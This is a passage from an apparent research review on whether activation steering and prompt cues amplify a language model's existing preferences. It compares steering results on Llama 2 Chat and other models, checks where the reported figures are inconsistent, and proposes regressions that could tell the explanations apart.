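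The size of the model's preference also affected steering. Questions on which one answer was far more probable than the other produced longer differences that pointed in more similar directions, so their average vector was longer. Vectors from these questions steered more strongly, but much of this advantage disappeared when the researchers made all the vectors the same length.

### A vector that helped overall and hurt where the model already agreed

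Im and Li start from a theorem about what the average difference achieves. Let h₊ and h₋ be the activations after the matching and the opposite answer to the same question. They look for the vector v that brings h₋ as close as possible to its partner, by minimising

L(v) = E‖h₊ − (h₋ + v)‖².

The derivative is 2v − 2E[h₊ − h₋], which is zero when v = E[h₊ − h₋]. The average difference, which contrastive activation addition uses, is therefore the best single vector for this purpose. But the theorem covers only moving negative examples. If every pair differs by exactly d, adding d to h₋ lands on h₊, while adding it to h₊ overshoots by the same distance. The paper doesn't include this case, but if a share q of the examples were already at the target and had to stay there, the vector with the smallest total squared error would be (1 − q)d, which is half as long as d when half the examples are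 already in place.

The theorem also measures distances between activations, but a short distance doesn't guarantee the right answer. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (Shih, Winnicki and Darve, 2026) tested this with function vectors, which average the output of selected attention heads over prompts that demonstrate a task. The researchers replaced the activation at one layer with the one the model produces when it performs the task correctly. This achieved less than 2% of the gain from also replacing the activations at all the remaining layers. The steering vectors that did work were 77 times as long as the typical natural change in a Qwen model and 26 times as long in a Llama model. In those two cases, at least, steering succeeded without putting the activation where it would naturally have been.

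Im and Li steered the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 Chat at layer 13. They tested seven behaviours, using questions with two lettered answers, and compared several ways of computing a vector. For each, they chose the multiplier between 0.5 and 3 that worked best on a separate validation set. They then measured the change on only those test questions where the unsteered model already gave the target answer the higher probability.

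The table below gives the probability of the target answer, in percent. Im and Li don't report averages without steering, so the first column of figures comes from Panickssery and colleagues, who tested four of the behaviours on the same model. The last column shows results for a vector taken from a classifier trained to separate the two kinds of activation.

| Behaviour | All questions, unsteered | All questions, average difference added | Change where the model already favoured the target, average difference | Same questions, classifier vector |
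|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination with other AIs | 30 | 69 | −9.1 | +8.8 |
| Corrigibility | 64 | 86 | −44.4 | +10.7 |
| One-boxing (a choice in a decision puzzle) | not reported | 65 | −6.6 | +12.4 |
| Refusal | 74 | 88 | −33.5 | +2.6 |
| Self-awareness | not reported | 65 | −20.8 | +1.4 |
| Survival instinct | 34 | 62 | −53.3 | +7.4 |
| Wealth seeking | not reported | 64 | −24.0 | +9.8 |

Adding the average difference lowered the target's probability on already favourable questions for all seven behaviours. Yet it raised the overall average for the four behaviours with a known starting point, so the other questions must have gained a great deal, including at least 39 points on average for coordination. Im and Li conclude that the vector moves negative examples toward positive ones, as it was built to do, but fails on examples that are already positive. *Identifying and Transferring Reasoning-Critical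 Neurons* (2026) describes a similar trade-off in reasoning tasks, where steering corrected faulty reasoning but made some correct answers wrong.

Some of these numbers are inconsistent. After a fall of 33.5 points, the favourable refusal questions could average at most 66.5%. For all questions to average 88%, no more than about 37% of them could be in that group. The rest began at 50% or below by definition, so the unsteered average could have been at most 69%, but Panickssery and colleagues measured 74%. The corrigibility figures are consistent only if roughly a third of the questions began near 100% and the others averaged just under 50%, which is hard to believe. Im and Li may have used different multipliers for the two measurements, or different test questions from the earlier study. Either way, the sizes of these two falls are doubtful.

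The samples were probably small as well. Every accuracy in Im and Li's tables is an even percentage, which suggests 50 test questions per behaviour, the number that Panickssery and colleagues used. For a behaviour such as coordination, the favourable group might contain only about fifteen questions, and Im and Li report no confidence intervals.

### Could the measurements explain the clash?

Im and Li used probabilities, while Yu and colleagues compared gains in log-probability. This difference can't reverse an effect if the two answers share all the probability, but strong steering can also move probability to other tokens, as in the theory of Taimeskhanov and colleagues. In that case, both studies could be right about the same model. For example, if the target letter falls from 0.85 to 0.50 and the opposite letter from 0.10 to 0.03, the target loses 35 percentage points, but its log-odds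 against the opposite letter rise from 2.1 to 2.8.

Im and Li's tables give only the probability of the target letter, so nobody can check this from the published figures. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) reports that steering moved the logit difference the wrong way in 29% to 43% of all samples, depending on the type of prompt used to create the vector. But those percentages combine questions where the model already preferred the target answer with questions where it preferred the other one.

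A ceiling effect is easier to dismiss. A probability near 1 has little room to rise, which could explain a small gain but not a fall of 53 points. The target also still had room to rise, since the classifier vector raised it on the same questions for every behaviour. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) provides further evidence that the starting level alone doesn't explain unequal effects. Steering a model away from agreeing with users reduced agreement by 88.9% on sycophantic items, which started at 93.2%, but by only 14.3% on correct statements of hard fact, which started at 95.7%. How readily the model agreed with both sides of a topic predicted the effect much better than the starting level did (a correlation of 0.88).

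Selection might account for part of Im and Li's result. Some questions enter the favourable group through an accident of wording or answer order. Almost any disturbance could remove that advantage, lowering the group's average and raising the average of the others. The same process would work against Yu and colleagues' finding, since it should shrink the model's initial leads. They also sorted the questions using answer letters but measured the effect on option texts.

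One of Im and Li's other vectors gives a rough check on whether the harm depends on the vector's content. It follows the direction in which the differences between paired activations vary most, and for corrigibility it was nearly at right angles to the direction that separates the two answers. It pulled several overall averages toward 50%, as a general disturbance would, from 30% to 47% for coordination and from 74% to 64% for refusal. On favourable questions it lowered the target by 12.6 points for coordination and 19.4 for self-awareness, about as much as the average-difference vector did. For those two behaviours, the harm may have little to do with the vector's content.

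Losing an accidental advantage can't be the whole explanation, because that should bring a group back toward the others, not below them. On the favourable survival-instinct questions, the same vector raised the target by 6 points, while the average difference lowered it by 53. A fall that large leaves the group at 47% or less, below the 62% average for all questions.

### Strength, training and the source of the vector

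The studies also used very different steering strengths. Both added a multiple of an average difference between activations, but Yu and colleagues used at most a tenth of it and Im and Li at least half. These values aren't strictly comparable, because the models differ and one study recorded activations at answer letters and the other at the ends of option texts. But a gap this large matters if weak steering strengthens a model's existing preference and strong steering overshoots.

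Choosing one multiplier for a whole set of questions makes overshooting more likely. If most questions start out unfavourable, the best multiplier on average will suit them, and the favourable questions will be steered with the same multiplier. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) cites several studies in which a fixed strength steered some inputs too little and others too much. In *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery* (2026), steering a model to rely on the text in its prompt helped 10.2% of 137 questions and harmed none. At a strength one quarter higher, it helped 11.7% and harmed 1.5%. Harm rose with strength, as expected, but only two questions were harmed.

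Strong steering might also erase the initial ranking without reversing it. Cho (2026), in *Continuous Interpretive Steering for Scalar Diversity*, studied how readily a model's internal representation of a word like "some" suggests "not all". Cho moved the activations for 121 word pairs by the same amount and found almost no correlation between the pairs' rankings before and after (−0.02 to 0.05 in four models). The experiment compared activations with one another and never passed them on to the later layers, so it doesn't show what the models would have answered.

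The classifier vector is the best available check on the role of strength. In Im and Li's plot for corrigibility, it points in a similar direction to the average difference but is much shorter. It raised the target on favourable questions, as Yu and colleagues' result would predict for a gentle push, but it didn't favour the unwanted answer on unfavourable ones. Measured against the baselines from Panickssery and colleagues, its overall gains were about 12 points for coordination, 15 for corrigibility, 5 for refusal and 9 for survival instinct. Each is larger than the gain on favourable questions alone, so the unfavourable questions must have gained even more. Strength could therefore explain why Im and Li saw harm when steering agreed with the model's preference, but not why Yu and colleagues saw harm when the two conflicted.

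Llama 2 Chat also differs from Gemma-3-4B-PT in having had conversational training. No one has published an experiment that runs both procedures on a base model and its chat version. However, steering a chat model towards a behaviour it already favours doesn't always make that behaviour much less likely. Panickssery and colleagues trained Llama 2 Chat further to show each behaviour and then steered it with a multiplier of 1. For the six behaviours where this training worked, the average probability of the behaviour began between 0.80 and 1.00, and steering changed it by between −0.03 and +0.04. Some of those averages had no room to rise, but none fell by close to the amounts in Im and Li's table.

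The two results might differ because the vectors came from different kinds of questions. Yu and colleagues used only agreement questions, in which the correct answer was always the more probable one, so their vector could have represented probability as easily as correctness. Im and Li did not select questions this way. Where the model mostly opposed the behaviour, the target answer would usually have been the less probable one, so the average difference would have pointed toward less probable answers. Adding such a vector should weaken the model's initial preference on every question, making the target answer less probable where the model had favoured it and more probable where it had not, as Im and Li found.

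This explanation goes beyond what Yu and colleagues tested, since they report the direction of their conflict vectors but not the effect of steering with them. It also fits the individual behaviours badly. The model's average probability was below 50% for coordination and survival instinct, so those should have shown the largest falls. Survival instinct did, but coordination fell by only 9 points. Corrigibility and refusal started above 50% and should have risen, yet they fell by 44 and 34 points. The figures for corrigibility and refusal are doubtful, however, so the published data neither confirm nor refute the explanation.

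Both groups recorded activations after the answer had appeared, which may have weakened their vectors. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) compared activations from that point with those from just before the model produces the answer, and found that the earlier ones steered reliably while the later ones were much weaker.

A single experiment on Llama 2 Chat could distinguish between the two leading explanations. It would build one vector from agreement questions and another from conflict questions, scale them to the same length, and test each on both kinds of question with multipliers from 0.05 to 3. It would measure the effect as the log-odds between the two answer letters, which other tokens do not distort. If the effect depends on which questions the vector came from, the two vectors should have opposite effects even at low strength. If it depends on strength, both vectors should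 make the target answer more likely on favourable questions at small multipliers and less likely at large ones.

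## How steering varies across questions and surrounding prompts

Tan and colleagues say they were the first to analyse how the effect of steering varies from one question to the next. They measured a slope for every question and looked for what distinguished the questions with negative slopes, whereas the later studies held a vector fixed and sorted questions by the answer the model already preferred. In some datasets, nearly half the questions had negative slopes, meaning that steering worked backwards on them. Tan and colleagues traced part of this to the letter or word that stood for the wanted answer, while later researchers have mostly attributed it to vectors that fit their datasets badly. Neither explanation involves predisposition, but the published data don't rule it out as a cause.

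### Questions on which steering works backwards

Most of the 40 datasets came from tests that Ethan Perez and colleagues generated with a language model. Each of these has 1,000 two-answer questions about one behaviour, such as interest in science or the desire to avoid being shut down. Tan and colleagues used 40% of the questions to build a steering vector, 10% to choose settings and 50% for testing. They steered two chat models, Meta's Llama-2-7B-chat at layer 13 and Alibaba's Qwen-1.5-14B-chat at layer 21.

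A question is called anti-steerable if its slope is negative, and every behaviour had some anti-steerable questions. On the test of corrigibility, where steering worked well, the slopes formed a single cluster around a high value. On myopic reward they formed two clusters, and in some datasets with two clusters, one lay below zero.

A vector unrelated to the behaviour would also be expected to move about half the questions the wrong way, so the two clusters are more informative than the figure close to half. An unrelated vector would probably produce a single cluster around zero. Two separate clusters suggest that the questions differ in some way that determines how steering affects them, and one possible difference is what the model was already inclined to do on each question.

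The choice of layer doesn't explain the failures. When Tan and colleagues repeated the search over all layers on the datasets where steering worked worst, the best layer was almost always the one they had already used. Behaviours that were hard to steer in one model also tended to be hard to steer in the other, with a rank correlation of 0.77 between the two models' average slopes. Tan and colleagues conclude that steerability is mostly a property of the dataset. This doesn't rule out predisposition, because two chat models may well have the same inclinations on the same questions.

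### Easier to steer toward "Yes"

Tan and colleagues suspected that the vectors had captured something other than the intended behaviour, so they compared questions by how the matching answer was presented. The same vector often had a different average slope when (A) was the matching answer than when (B) was. In datasets with "Yes" and "No" as answers, the models were generally easier to steer toward "Yes". Neither letter had a similar advantage across datasets; the models were easier to steer toward (B) on the corrigibility dataset and toward (A) on one about self-awareness. The answer's letter and whether it was "Yes" or "No" explained much of the variation between questions in some datasets and little in others.

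The bias is surprising because the training questions were balanced. Suppose choosing (B) rather than (A) always adds the same vector b to the activations. A question with (B) as its matching answer then contributes +b to the steering vector, and a question with (A) contributes −b, so these contributions cancel across the training set. The remaining bias must come from something that balancing can't remove, such as later layers that respond more strongly to the same steering vector when the matching answer is (B). Correcting for the model's ordinary preference for a letter doesn't remove the bias either, because adding a constant to one letter's logit moves the whole curve of propensity against the multiplier up or down without changing its slope.

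The effect of answer position could easily be mistaken for amplification. Suppose a model leans toward (B) and is also easier to steer toward (B). Questions where (B) is the matching answer start at a log-odds of 1 and have a slope of 1.5, while questions where (A) is the matching answer start at −1 and have a slope of 0.5. Across all the questions, steerability rises by 0.5 for each extra unit of predisposition, which looks like the weak form of the claim, but the two are unrelated among questions with the same matching letter.

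The letter that was easier to steer toward changed between datasets, so a general preference for (B) probably doesn't explain the results. Steering could still have amplified an existing predisposition if a model's preferred letter also varied by dataset. Testing this would require comparing, for each dataset, the letter each model preferred without steering with the letter it was easier to steer toward.

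### Moving a vector to a different prompt

An operator may build a vector under one system prompt and use it under another. To imitate this, Tan and colleagues added instructions that encouraged or discouraged each behaviour, either in the system prompt or before the user's question. For a dataset about whether the model believes that humans are not watching it, the encouraging instruction was "You believe you are not being watched by humans", and the discouraging one left out the "not". In some tests, they built a vector under an encouraging system prompt and then used it where the user discouraged the behaviour.

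They measured how well a vector transfers by its relative steerability:

relative steerability = s(v_A, B) / s(v_B, B).

Here s(v, B) is the slope that vector v produces under prompt B, v_A is the vector built under prompt A, and v_B is the vector built under prompt B. If v_A has a slope of 1.2 under prompt B and v_B has a slope of 1.5, the relative steerability is 1.2/1.5 = 0.8. All the vectors for a dataset are scaled to the same length, so that none seems to transfer better just because it is longer.

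| Rank correlation between | Llama-2-7B-chat | Qwen-1.5-14B-chat |
|---|---|---|
| Average slope under the original prompt and under a changed prompt | 0.89 | 0.69 |
| Gap in unsteered propensity between two prompts and relative steerability | −0.26 | −0.46 |
| Gap in unsteered propensity between two prompts and similarity of their vectors | −0.63 | −0.86 |

Behaviours that were easy to steer under the original prompt mostly remained so under a changed one. Vectors transferred better when the unsteered model behaved similarly under the two prompts, but this relation is weak. The squared correlations show that this similarity accounts for about 7% of the variation in the ranks for Llama and 21% for Qwen. Several data points also come from the same dataset, so the plot has fewer independent observations than points. Tan and colleagues left out cases where the baseline slope was below 0.25,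 since dividing by a tiny slope gives meaningless ratios. The result therefore applies only where steering already worked to some degree.

Even a strong correlation here wouldn't be evidence of amplification, because the comparison ignores direction. Tan and colleagues use only the size of the gap, so an instruction that raises the propensity by 3 counts the same as one that lowers it by 3. If steering amplified existing inclinations, the model should be more steerable after the first instruction and less steerable after the second.

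Amplification would also not show up in the ratio. If an encouraging instruction doubled the model's response to every vector for the behaviour, the slopes of 1.2 and 1.5 would become 2.4 and 3.0, but the relative steerability would still be 0.8. Any factor common to both responses cancels, leaving mostly the difference between the vectors. This fits the bottom row of the table, where the gap in propensity is much more closely related to how similar the vectors are. An instruction that changes the model's behaviour also seems to change the vector one would extract.

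Tan and colleagues worry that steering will generalise worst when operators push a model toward something it doesn't normally do, which is when they most want steering. Their evidence supports this for vectors built under one prompt and used under another where the model behaves differently. The evidence is weaker for vectors built and used under the same prompt, so operators have a reason to build and test vectors on a deployment's own prompts.

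### Datasets without a common direction

In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun and colleagues reused 36 of these datasets and Llama-2-7B-chat. Steering moved the model the wrong way on about a third of questions overall, with the share ranging from 3% to 50% across datasets. Joschka Braun extended the work in a master's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, finished in June 2025 and posted in February 2026.

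Braun defines anti-steerable questions slightly differently from Tan, using the change in propensity at a multiplier of 1 instead of the slope. Suppose a question starts at log-odds of 4, and steering in either direction disrupts the model enough to lower this to 3. Braun would count the question as anti-steerable because the change is −1, but Tan would not, because equal drops at multipliers of 1 and −1 give a slope of zero. Braun's figures may therefore include some questions on which steering in either direction weakens a strong initial tendency toward the behaviour.

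Braun explains this by how a steering vector is made, as the average of the activation differences from the training questions. The average represents each difference well if they all point in similar directions, but if they point in many directions, much of it cancels and what is left may fit few of the questions. Braun measured this agreement by the cosine similarity between each difference and the vector, which is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. Datasets with higher agreement had larger average effects and fewer anti-steerable questions.

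The thesis also reports that the individual differences were, on average, about twice as long as the steering vector in the most steerable datasets and more than four times as long in the least steerable. If all the differences in a dataset had the same length, their average cosine with the steering vector would be 1 divided by this ratio, or about 0.5 for the most steerable datasets and under 0.25 for the least steerable. Relative to their average, the lengths varied by a similar amount within each dataset whether or not steering worked, so Braun attributes poor steering to variation in the directions of the differences.

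A second measure gave the same picture. Braun placed all the activations along the line of the steering vector and computed

d′ = |mean₊ − mean₋| / √((variance₊ + variance₋)/2),

which is the distance between the average positions of the matching and opposite answers, divided by their typical spread. Where steering worked well the two groups hardly overlapped, and where it worked badly they overlapped a great deal.

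Other directions seemed to separate the answers even in the least steerable datasets. Linear discriminant analysis, which accounts for the shape of each group, left no overlap. But this is weak evidence that a better direction exists, because Braun fitted the method to 1,000 activations with 4,096 dimensions each and tested the separation on the same activations. With so many dimensions, a flat boundary can almost always separate 1,000 points perfectly, even if their labels are random.

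### Bad estimates and bad averages

A steering vector could be badly estimated because too few training questions made the average noisy, which more questions would fix. But in Braun's thesis, a vector built from 150 questions had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with one built from 500 for most datasets. The similarity is slightly inflated because the 150 questions came from the same 500, but this kind of noise can't plausibly explain reversals on a third of all questions. The more serious possibility is that the average is accurate but no single vector suits all the questions.

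Braun and colleagues also tried seven ways of writing the training prompts, with and without instructions, worked examples and a prefilled answer. The resulting vectors for the same behaviour sometimes had little in common, with cosine similarities between 0.07 and 0.86. None of the seven was clearly best, and a dataset that was hard to steer with one was usually hard to steer with the others. They conclude that steering is unreliable because of how the model represents the behaviour, and that better training prompts won't fix it.

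For some pairs of prompt types, the thesis found that one vector tended to work well on the questions where the other worked badly. All the vectors were tested on the same questions in the same format, so the model's predisposition on each question was the same for every vector. If predisposition alone determined which questions reverse, and always in the same way, the vectors should have worked well on the same questions. Any effect of predisposition must therefore depend on the vector too.

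### Signal and noise across six models

Bhattarai and Alhanai extended this work in September 2026 to six instruction-tuned models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families, with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Their 38 datasets comprised 26 on personas, five on truthfulness and seven on safety. They measured how cleanly the training activations separate with a signal-to-noise ratio,

SNR = ‖μ‖² / (Tr Σ₊ + Tr Σ₋).

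The numerator is the squared length of the steering vector μ. The denominator is the total variance of the activations for matching answers around their average, plus the same for opposite answers. The ratio is high when the two averages are far apart and each group's activations are close to its average.

SNR correlated with steerability at 0.76 across all models, datasets and layers, and at 0.69 to 0.82 within individual models. The correlation was 0.74 after removing average differences either between datasets or between layers. The rank correlation dropped to 0.56 after removing differences between datasets, so the relationship partly reflects those differences. Average agreement with the steering vector, the measure Braun used, correlated with steerability almost as strongly.

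Vector length explains part of the correlation between SNR and steerability, because SNR includes the squared length and a longer vector changes the model's activations more at the same multiplier. Bhattarai and Alhanai tested squared length alone on the persona datasets, and SNR predicted steerability better in five of the six models. Length therefore doesn't explain all of the correlation, but the comparison doesn't show how well SNR would predict steerability among vectors of equal length. In Braun's data, length can't explain the anti-steerable questions, since changing a vector's length doesn't reverse its direction.

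To find out what SNR detects, Bhattarai and Alhanai made artificial activations with a known true direction and mixed in other features as noise. SNR had a rank correlation of 0.91 with how closely the estimated vector matched the true direction. This supports the idea that a high SNR goes with a well-recovered direction. However, all the artificial examples share one true direction, and it is unclear whether this is true of the datasets where steering fails.

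The unit of analysis matters even more for amplification, because each data point is one dataset at one layer, with propensity averaged over all the test questions. A correlation of 0.76 means that SNR accounts for about 58% of the variation between these averages, but it doesn't show which questions within a dataset move the wrong way. Bhattarai and Alhanai describe their results as correlational.

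### When predisposition makes a direction look bad

A poor direction and an effect of predisposition may be two descriptions of the same thing. In Yu and colleagues' plot, vectors built from agreement and conflict questions pointed in nearly opposite directions. If they are opposed, the differences in a dataset that mixes the two kinds of question cancel, so directional agreement is low.

Suppose the activations reflect only how probable an answer is, along some direction w. The more probable answer lies at +0.5 and the less probable one at −0.5, and all other variation adds 2 to the denominator of SNR. If the model prefers the wanted answer on every training question, the steering vector has length 1 and SNR is 0.5. If the model prefers it on only 70% of them, the wanted answers average +0.2 and the opposite answers −0.2, so the length falls to 0.4. The answers within each group also vary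 more, which raises the denominator to 2.42. SNR drops to 0.16/2.42, or about 0.07, even though the other variation is the same and only the predispositions have changed.

If pushing along w favours whichever answer is ahead, this vector helps the wanted answer on the 70% of questions where the model already preferred it and harms it on the other 30%. A researcher would see a low SNR, poor agreement between directions and many anti-steerable questions, and could reasonably attribute these results to the direction. If the model already preferred the wanted answer on only 30% of questions, the average would point the other way along w. Steering would then probably shrink the lead of whichever answer was ahead, harming the wanted answer where the model had preferred it. The same mechanism could therefore make the relation between predisposition and steerability positive in one dataset and negative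 in another, and a correlation over all datasets might show neither.

Braun regards Tan's letter bias as one case of directions that don't align, and predisposition could be another. But there is no published evidence that the less steerable datasets have an even mix of agreement and conflict questions. Checking this would require only the unsteered scores.

Separation can't fully explain reversals. Torop, Masoomi and Dy (2026), in *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors*, built vectors for individual attention heads, the parts of a layer that move information between tokens. They tested Gemma 3 12B, Qwen 2.5 14B and Olmo 3 7B on five concepts. Some vectors separated texts with a concept from texts without it very well, yet adding them consistently made the models express the concept less. These vectors also made later heads that detect the concept respond as though it were absent.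 Torop and colleagues used that response to decide when to reverse a vector's sign, which improved an established steering method in 27 of 30 experiments. But these reversals hold on average across a set of prompts, so they don't explain why one vector helps some questions and harms others.

*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) suggests that steering can also fail because a model may represent a concept clearly in a direction that has little influence on its output. This could explain why steering fails for an entire concept, and the paper found that better alignment with the output predicted stronger steering across 24 families of concepts. It can't explain reversals on individual questions, because the paper treats the rest of the network as roughly linear. Under that approximation, adding a given vector changes the output by the same amount on every prompt, regardless of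 the original activation.

### An analysis that could tell the explanations apart

A suitable test would take one dataset and one vector, and fit the regression

s_i = β₀ + β₁m₀,i + β₂B_i + β₃Y_i + β₄c_i + error.

Here s_i is the slope for question i and m₀,i is its unsteered propensity. B_i is 1 if the matching answer is (B) and 0 if it is (A). For questions answered "Yes" or "No", Y_i is 1 if the matching answer is "Yes" and 0 if it is "No". c_i is the cosine similarity between the question's own activation difference and the steering vector. Using one vector for all the questions holds its length and overall quality fixed.

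β₁ would be zero under a uniform shift, and the weak form predicts that it is positive. The strong form also requires negative slopes on conflict questions and positive slopes on agreement questions, so the researcher would need to plot the slopes as well as fit the line. If the model's preference for a letter explains the whole effect, β₁ should fall to zero once the equation includes B_i and Y_i. Presenting every question with its answers in both orders would be better still, because averaging over the orders separates the model's view of the content from its preference for a letter.

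If β₁ falls to about zero when c_i is added to the regression, predisposition may have been irrelevant, or it may have affected steering by changing the direction, as in the example with w. The researcher should therefore report the regression with and without c_i. Each dataset also needs its own regression, since β₁ could be positive in one and negative in another.

None of these papers reports such a regression, or any other relation between the slopes of individual questions and their unsteered propensities. Tan and colleagues came closest, since they measured each question's unsteered propensity. Most of their datasets have 500 test questions, enough to detect a correlation of about 0.1. Their slope also suits this purpose because the unsteered score has no weight in it. Braun's measure subtracts that score, so if an accident of wording raised the score and steering removed the effect,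 the result would be a spurious negative relation.

*Understanding and Mitigating Dataset Corruption in LLM Steering* (2026) provides some indirect evidence against amplification. It found that steering models toward incorrigibility had a strong effect, while steering them toward corrigibility had less, which it attributes to the models' high corrigibility without steering. But a model that already gives the corrigible answer most of the time has little room to give it more often, which could cause the same asymmetry no matter how far its log-odds move.

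Even a clear β₁ would leave some doubt, because questions with different predispositions also differ in content. The added instructions in Tan's experiment could vary the predisposition while the question, the letters and the vector stay the same. For each question, one could apply the vector after an encouraging instruction and after a discouraging one, and check whether the slope rises with the unsteered propensity. The instruction might still affect steering in ways other than changing the model's predisposition, but the comparison would test the direction of the effect, which relative steerability cannot do.

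## Steering through the text of the prompt

An operator who can't edit a model's activations can still steer it by adding words to the prompt. An instruction, a stated wish or a few worked examples may push a model toward an answer, and may work better when the model is already inclined to give it. Prompts that push in opposite directions can have unequal effects. In tests of myopic rewards by Panickssery and colleagues, a system prompt asking for the behaviour changed the model's answers much more than one asking for its opposite.

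### Skewed baselines in an early benchmark

Miehling, Desmond and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Prompt Steerability of Large Language Models*, tested six chat models on 32 traits, such as agreeableness and openness. They listed statements expressing a trait, or its opposite, in the system prompt as principles to follow. They then asked the model yes-or-no questions about the same trait and computed an index of how far its answers had moved:

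γ⁺ = [W(p, p̂⁺) − W(pₖ, p̂⁺)] / W(p̂⁺, p̂⁻).

Here p describes the model's answers before steering and pₖ its answers after k statements. p̂⁺ and p̂⁻ describe models that always show the trait and its opposite, respectively. W is the Wasserstein distance, the average distance probability must move to turn one distribution into another. The index is therefore roughly the change in the probability of the trait, as a fraction of the full range.

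Miehling and colleagues concluded that skewed baselines limit steering by prompt, and that models are also hard to steer in some directions where they have room to move. Phi-3-mini showed openness with a probability of 0.97 before any steering, so a prompt asking for openness could hardly raise its index. A single statement in the prompt moved Llama 3 8B by an average of 0.22 toward the traits and 0.56 away from them. But that model's starting probabilities averaged about 0.75 across the 32 traits, which left about three times as much room to fall as to rise. This may explain most of the difference between 0.22 and 0.56. The researchers computed the log-odds of "yes" against "no" on every question but used only which answer was more likely. The log-odds themselves would have helped to settle how much of the difference is due to room.

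They also cite a 2023 theorem by Wolf and colleagues that, under certain assumptions, some prompt can amplify any behaviour a model already shows, meaning only that it makes the behaviour more likely. The theorem doesn't compare a prompt's effect where the behaviour was likely with its effect where it was unlikely.

### Moral dilemmas with matched cues

The newer *Moral Preferences of LLMs Under Directed Contextual Influence* (Blandfort, Karayil and colleagues, 2026) measures the effect of prompts in log-odds and tests prompts that favour either option. The researchers asked models which of two groups to save from death, for example five young people or six old ones. The groups differed in age, gender, wealth, handedness or nationality, and each had one to ten members. The researchers asked about all 100 combinations of group sizes, eight times each, and varied which group came first. They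 repeated this with a cue favouring one group, and again with the same cue favouring the other.

They used seven kinds of cue:

- a survey in which people preferred to save the group
- the user's own preference for the group
- a statement that favouring the group would make the user happy
- a claim that a helpful and thoughtful AI assistant would favour the group
- a vague memory of hearing that people tend to prefer the group, which they call weak evidence
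- a system prompt telling the model that it belonged to the group
- three worked examples that favoured the group although it had fewer people

The five models were OpenAI's GPT-5.2, xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, Alibaba's Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek V3.2. Each model answered both directly and after writing out a chain of thought.

Many model providers don't reveal token probabilities, so the researchers counted answers instead. They added 0.5 to each count to avoid dividing by zero, and defined steerability toward a group d as

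s(d) = ln(odds of d with a cue toward d) − ln(odds of d without a cue).

There is no multiplier, so steerability here is the change one cue produces, not a slope. A negative value means the cue backfired and the model chose the group less often. The asymmetry is s(B) − s(A), which is positive if the model is easier to push toward B. Cues changed the models' choices significantly in 68% of cases, by an average of 15 percentage points or 1.09 in log-odds. When the models did not use reasoning, repeating the baseline changed it by only 1.1 points on average.

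### Easier to push further

When a model had a clear preference, it was generally easier to push further in that direction. The table gives one example, where the user stated a preference for saving the young or the old. The last two columns are calculated from the percentages.

| Model | Chose the young, no cue | User prefers the young | User prefers the old | Log-odds gain toward the young | Log-odds gain toward the old |
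|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 57% | 90% | 70% | 1.9 | −0.6 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 90% | 95% | 91% | 0.8 | −0.2 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 77% | 97% | 45% | 2.2 | 1.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 71% | 100% | 27% | very large | 1.9 |

All four models leaned toward the young. Measured in log-odds, all four also moved further toward the young than toward the old, but measured in percentage points, DeepSeek and Llama moved further toward the old.

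Comparing log-odds would normally settle the matter, but log-odds are unstable for rates near 0% or 100%. If a model chooses one group 792 times out of 800 and a cue raises this to 800, the corrected log-odds rise by 2.8, although only eight answers have changed. Llama chose the young every time, so its gain depends mostly on the 0.5 that the researchers added as a correction. Cases like this may explain part of the average asymmetry toward preferred groups.

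The weak form makes a more exact prediction if steerability toward a group rises linearly with that group's log-odds before the cue, so that s(d) = a + k·m₀(d). With two groups, the starting log-odds are equal and opposite, so the asymmetry toward the preferred group is 2k times the size of the preference. It should be zero for a neutral model and grow linearly with the preference.

The data don't follow this pattern. Among cases with a clear preference, Blandfort and colleagues found no significant correlation between the strength of the preference and the asymmetry toward it. When they took account of which group the model preferred, by correlating signed preference with signed asymmetry, the correlation was 0.26, so preference accounts for about 7% of the variation. When they ignored direction, stronger preferences went with larger asymmetries but explained only about 10% of the variation.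 That last analysis lists 546 cases, but the design yields 350, and the researchers don't explain the difference.

### Strong preferences that were easier to weaken

Blandfort and colleagues found the opposite relation on another task. They used questions from BBQ, a test of social stereotypes, that give no information about which of two people fits a description, and removed the "unknown" option so that the models had to pick one. The correlation between preference and asymmetry was −0.37, so models with stronger preferences tended to be easier to push away from them.

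The definition of asymmetry suggests one reason. Writing L for the log-odds of B, it can be rearranged as

asymmetry = L(cue toward B) + L(cue toward A) − 2L(no cue).

If a cue is strong enough to settle the answer by itself, the model's preference no longer affects the answer. Suppose each cue makes the model choose the group that cue favours 90% of the time. The first two terms cancel, leaving −2L(no cue), so the model looks easier to push away from its preference only because it started further from the answer that cue favours. This may well have happened on BBQ, where the cue was the only evidence in the prompt.

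Another possible reason is that cues favouring a disadvantaged group have more effect on models. When asked who had a bad trait, models picked the low-income person 68% of the time. Cues toward the high-income person lowered this to 49%, but cues toward the low-income person raised it only to 71%. When asked who had a good trait, models picked the low-income person 42% of the time. Cues toward the high-income person lowered this to 27%, and cues toward the low-income person raised it to 64%. In both cases, the cues that favoured the low-income person changed the answers more.

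Models were also easier to push toward saving the poor, whom they already preferred to save. The same willingness would therefore look like amplifying a preference in the life-saving dilemmas and like correcting a stereotype on BBQ. The researchers didn't test this explanation, and it doesn't fit the BBQ questions about age, where the two directions had similar effects.

They also used DailyDilemmas, a collection of everyday moral problems in which each option reflects a value such as honesty or loyalty. They report the correlation for this dataset as −0.36 in one part of the paper and 0.07 in another, so the result supports neither a positive nor a negative correlation.

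A small pilot with GPT-5.2 produced an extreme exception, in which a cue that agreed with a strong preference reversed it. When asked which queue of visa applicants to process first, the model chose applicants linked to a Christian parish over those linked to an Islamic centre 89% of the time. When the prompt said that the office usually prioritised the parish applicants, the model chose them only 11% of the time.

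### Asymmetry without a preference

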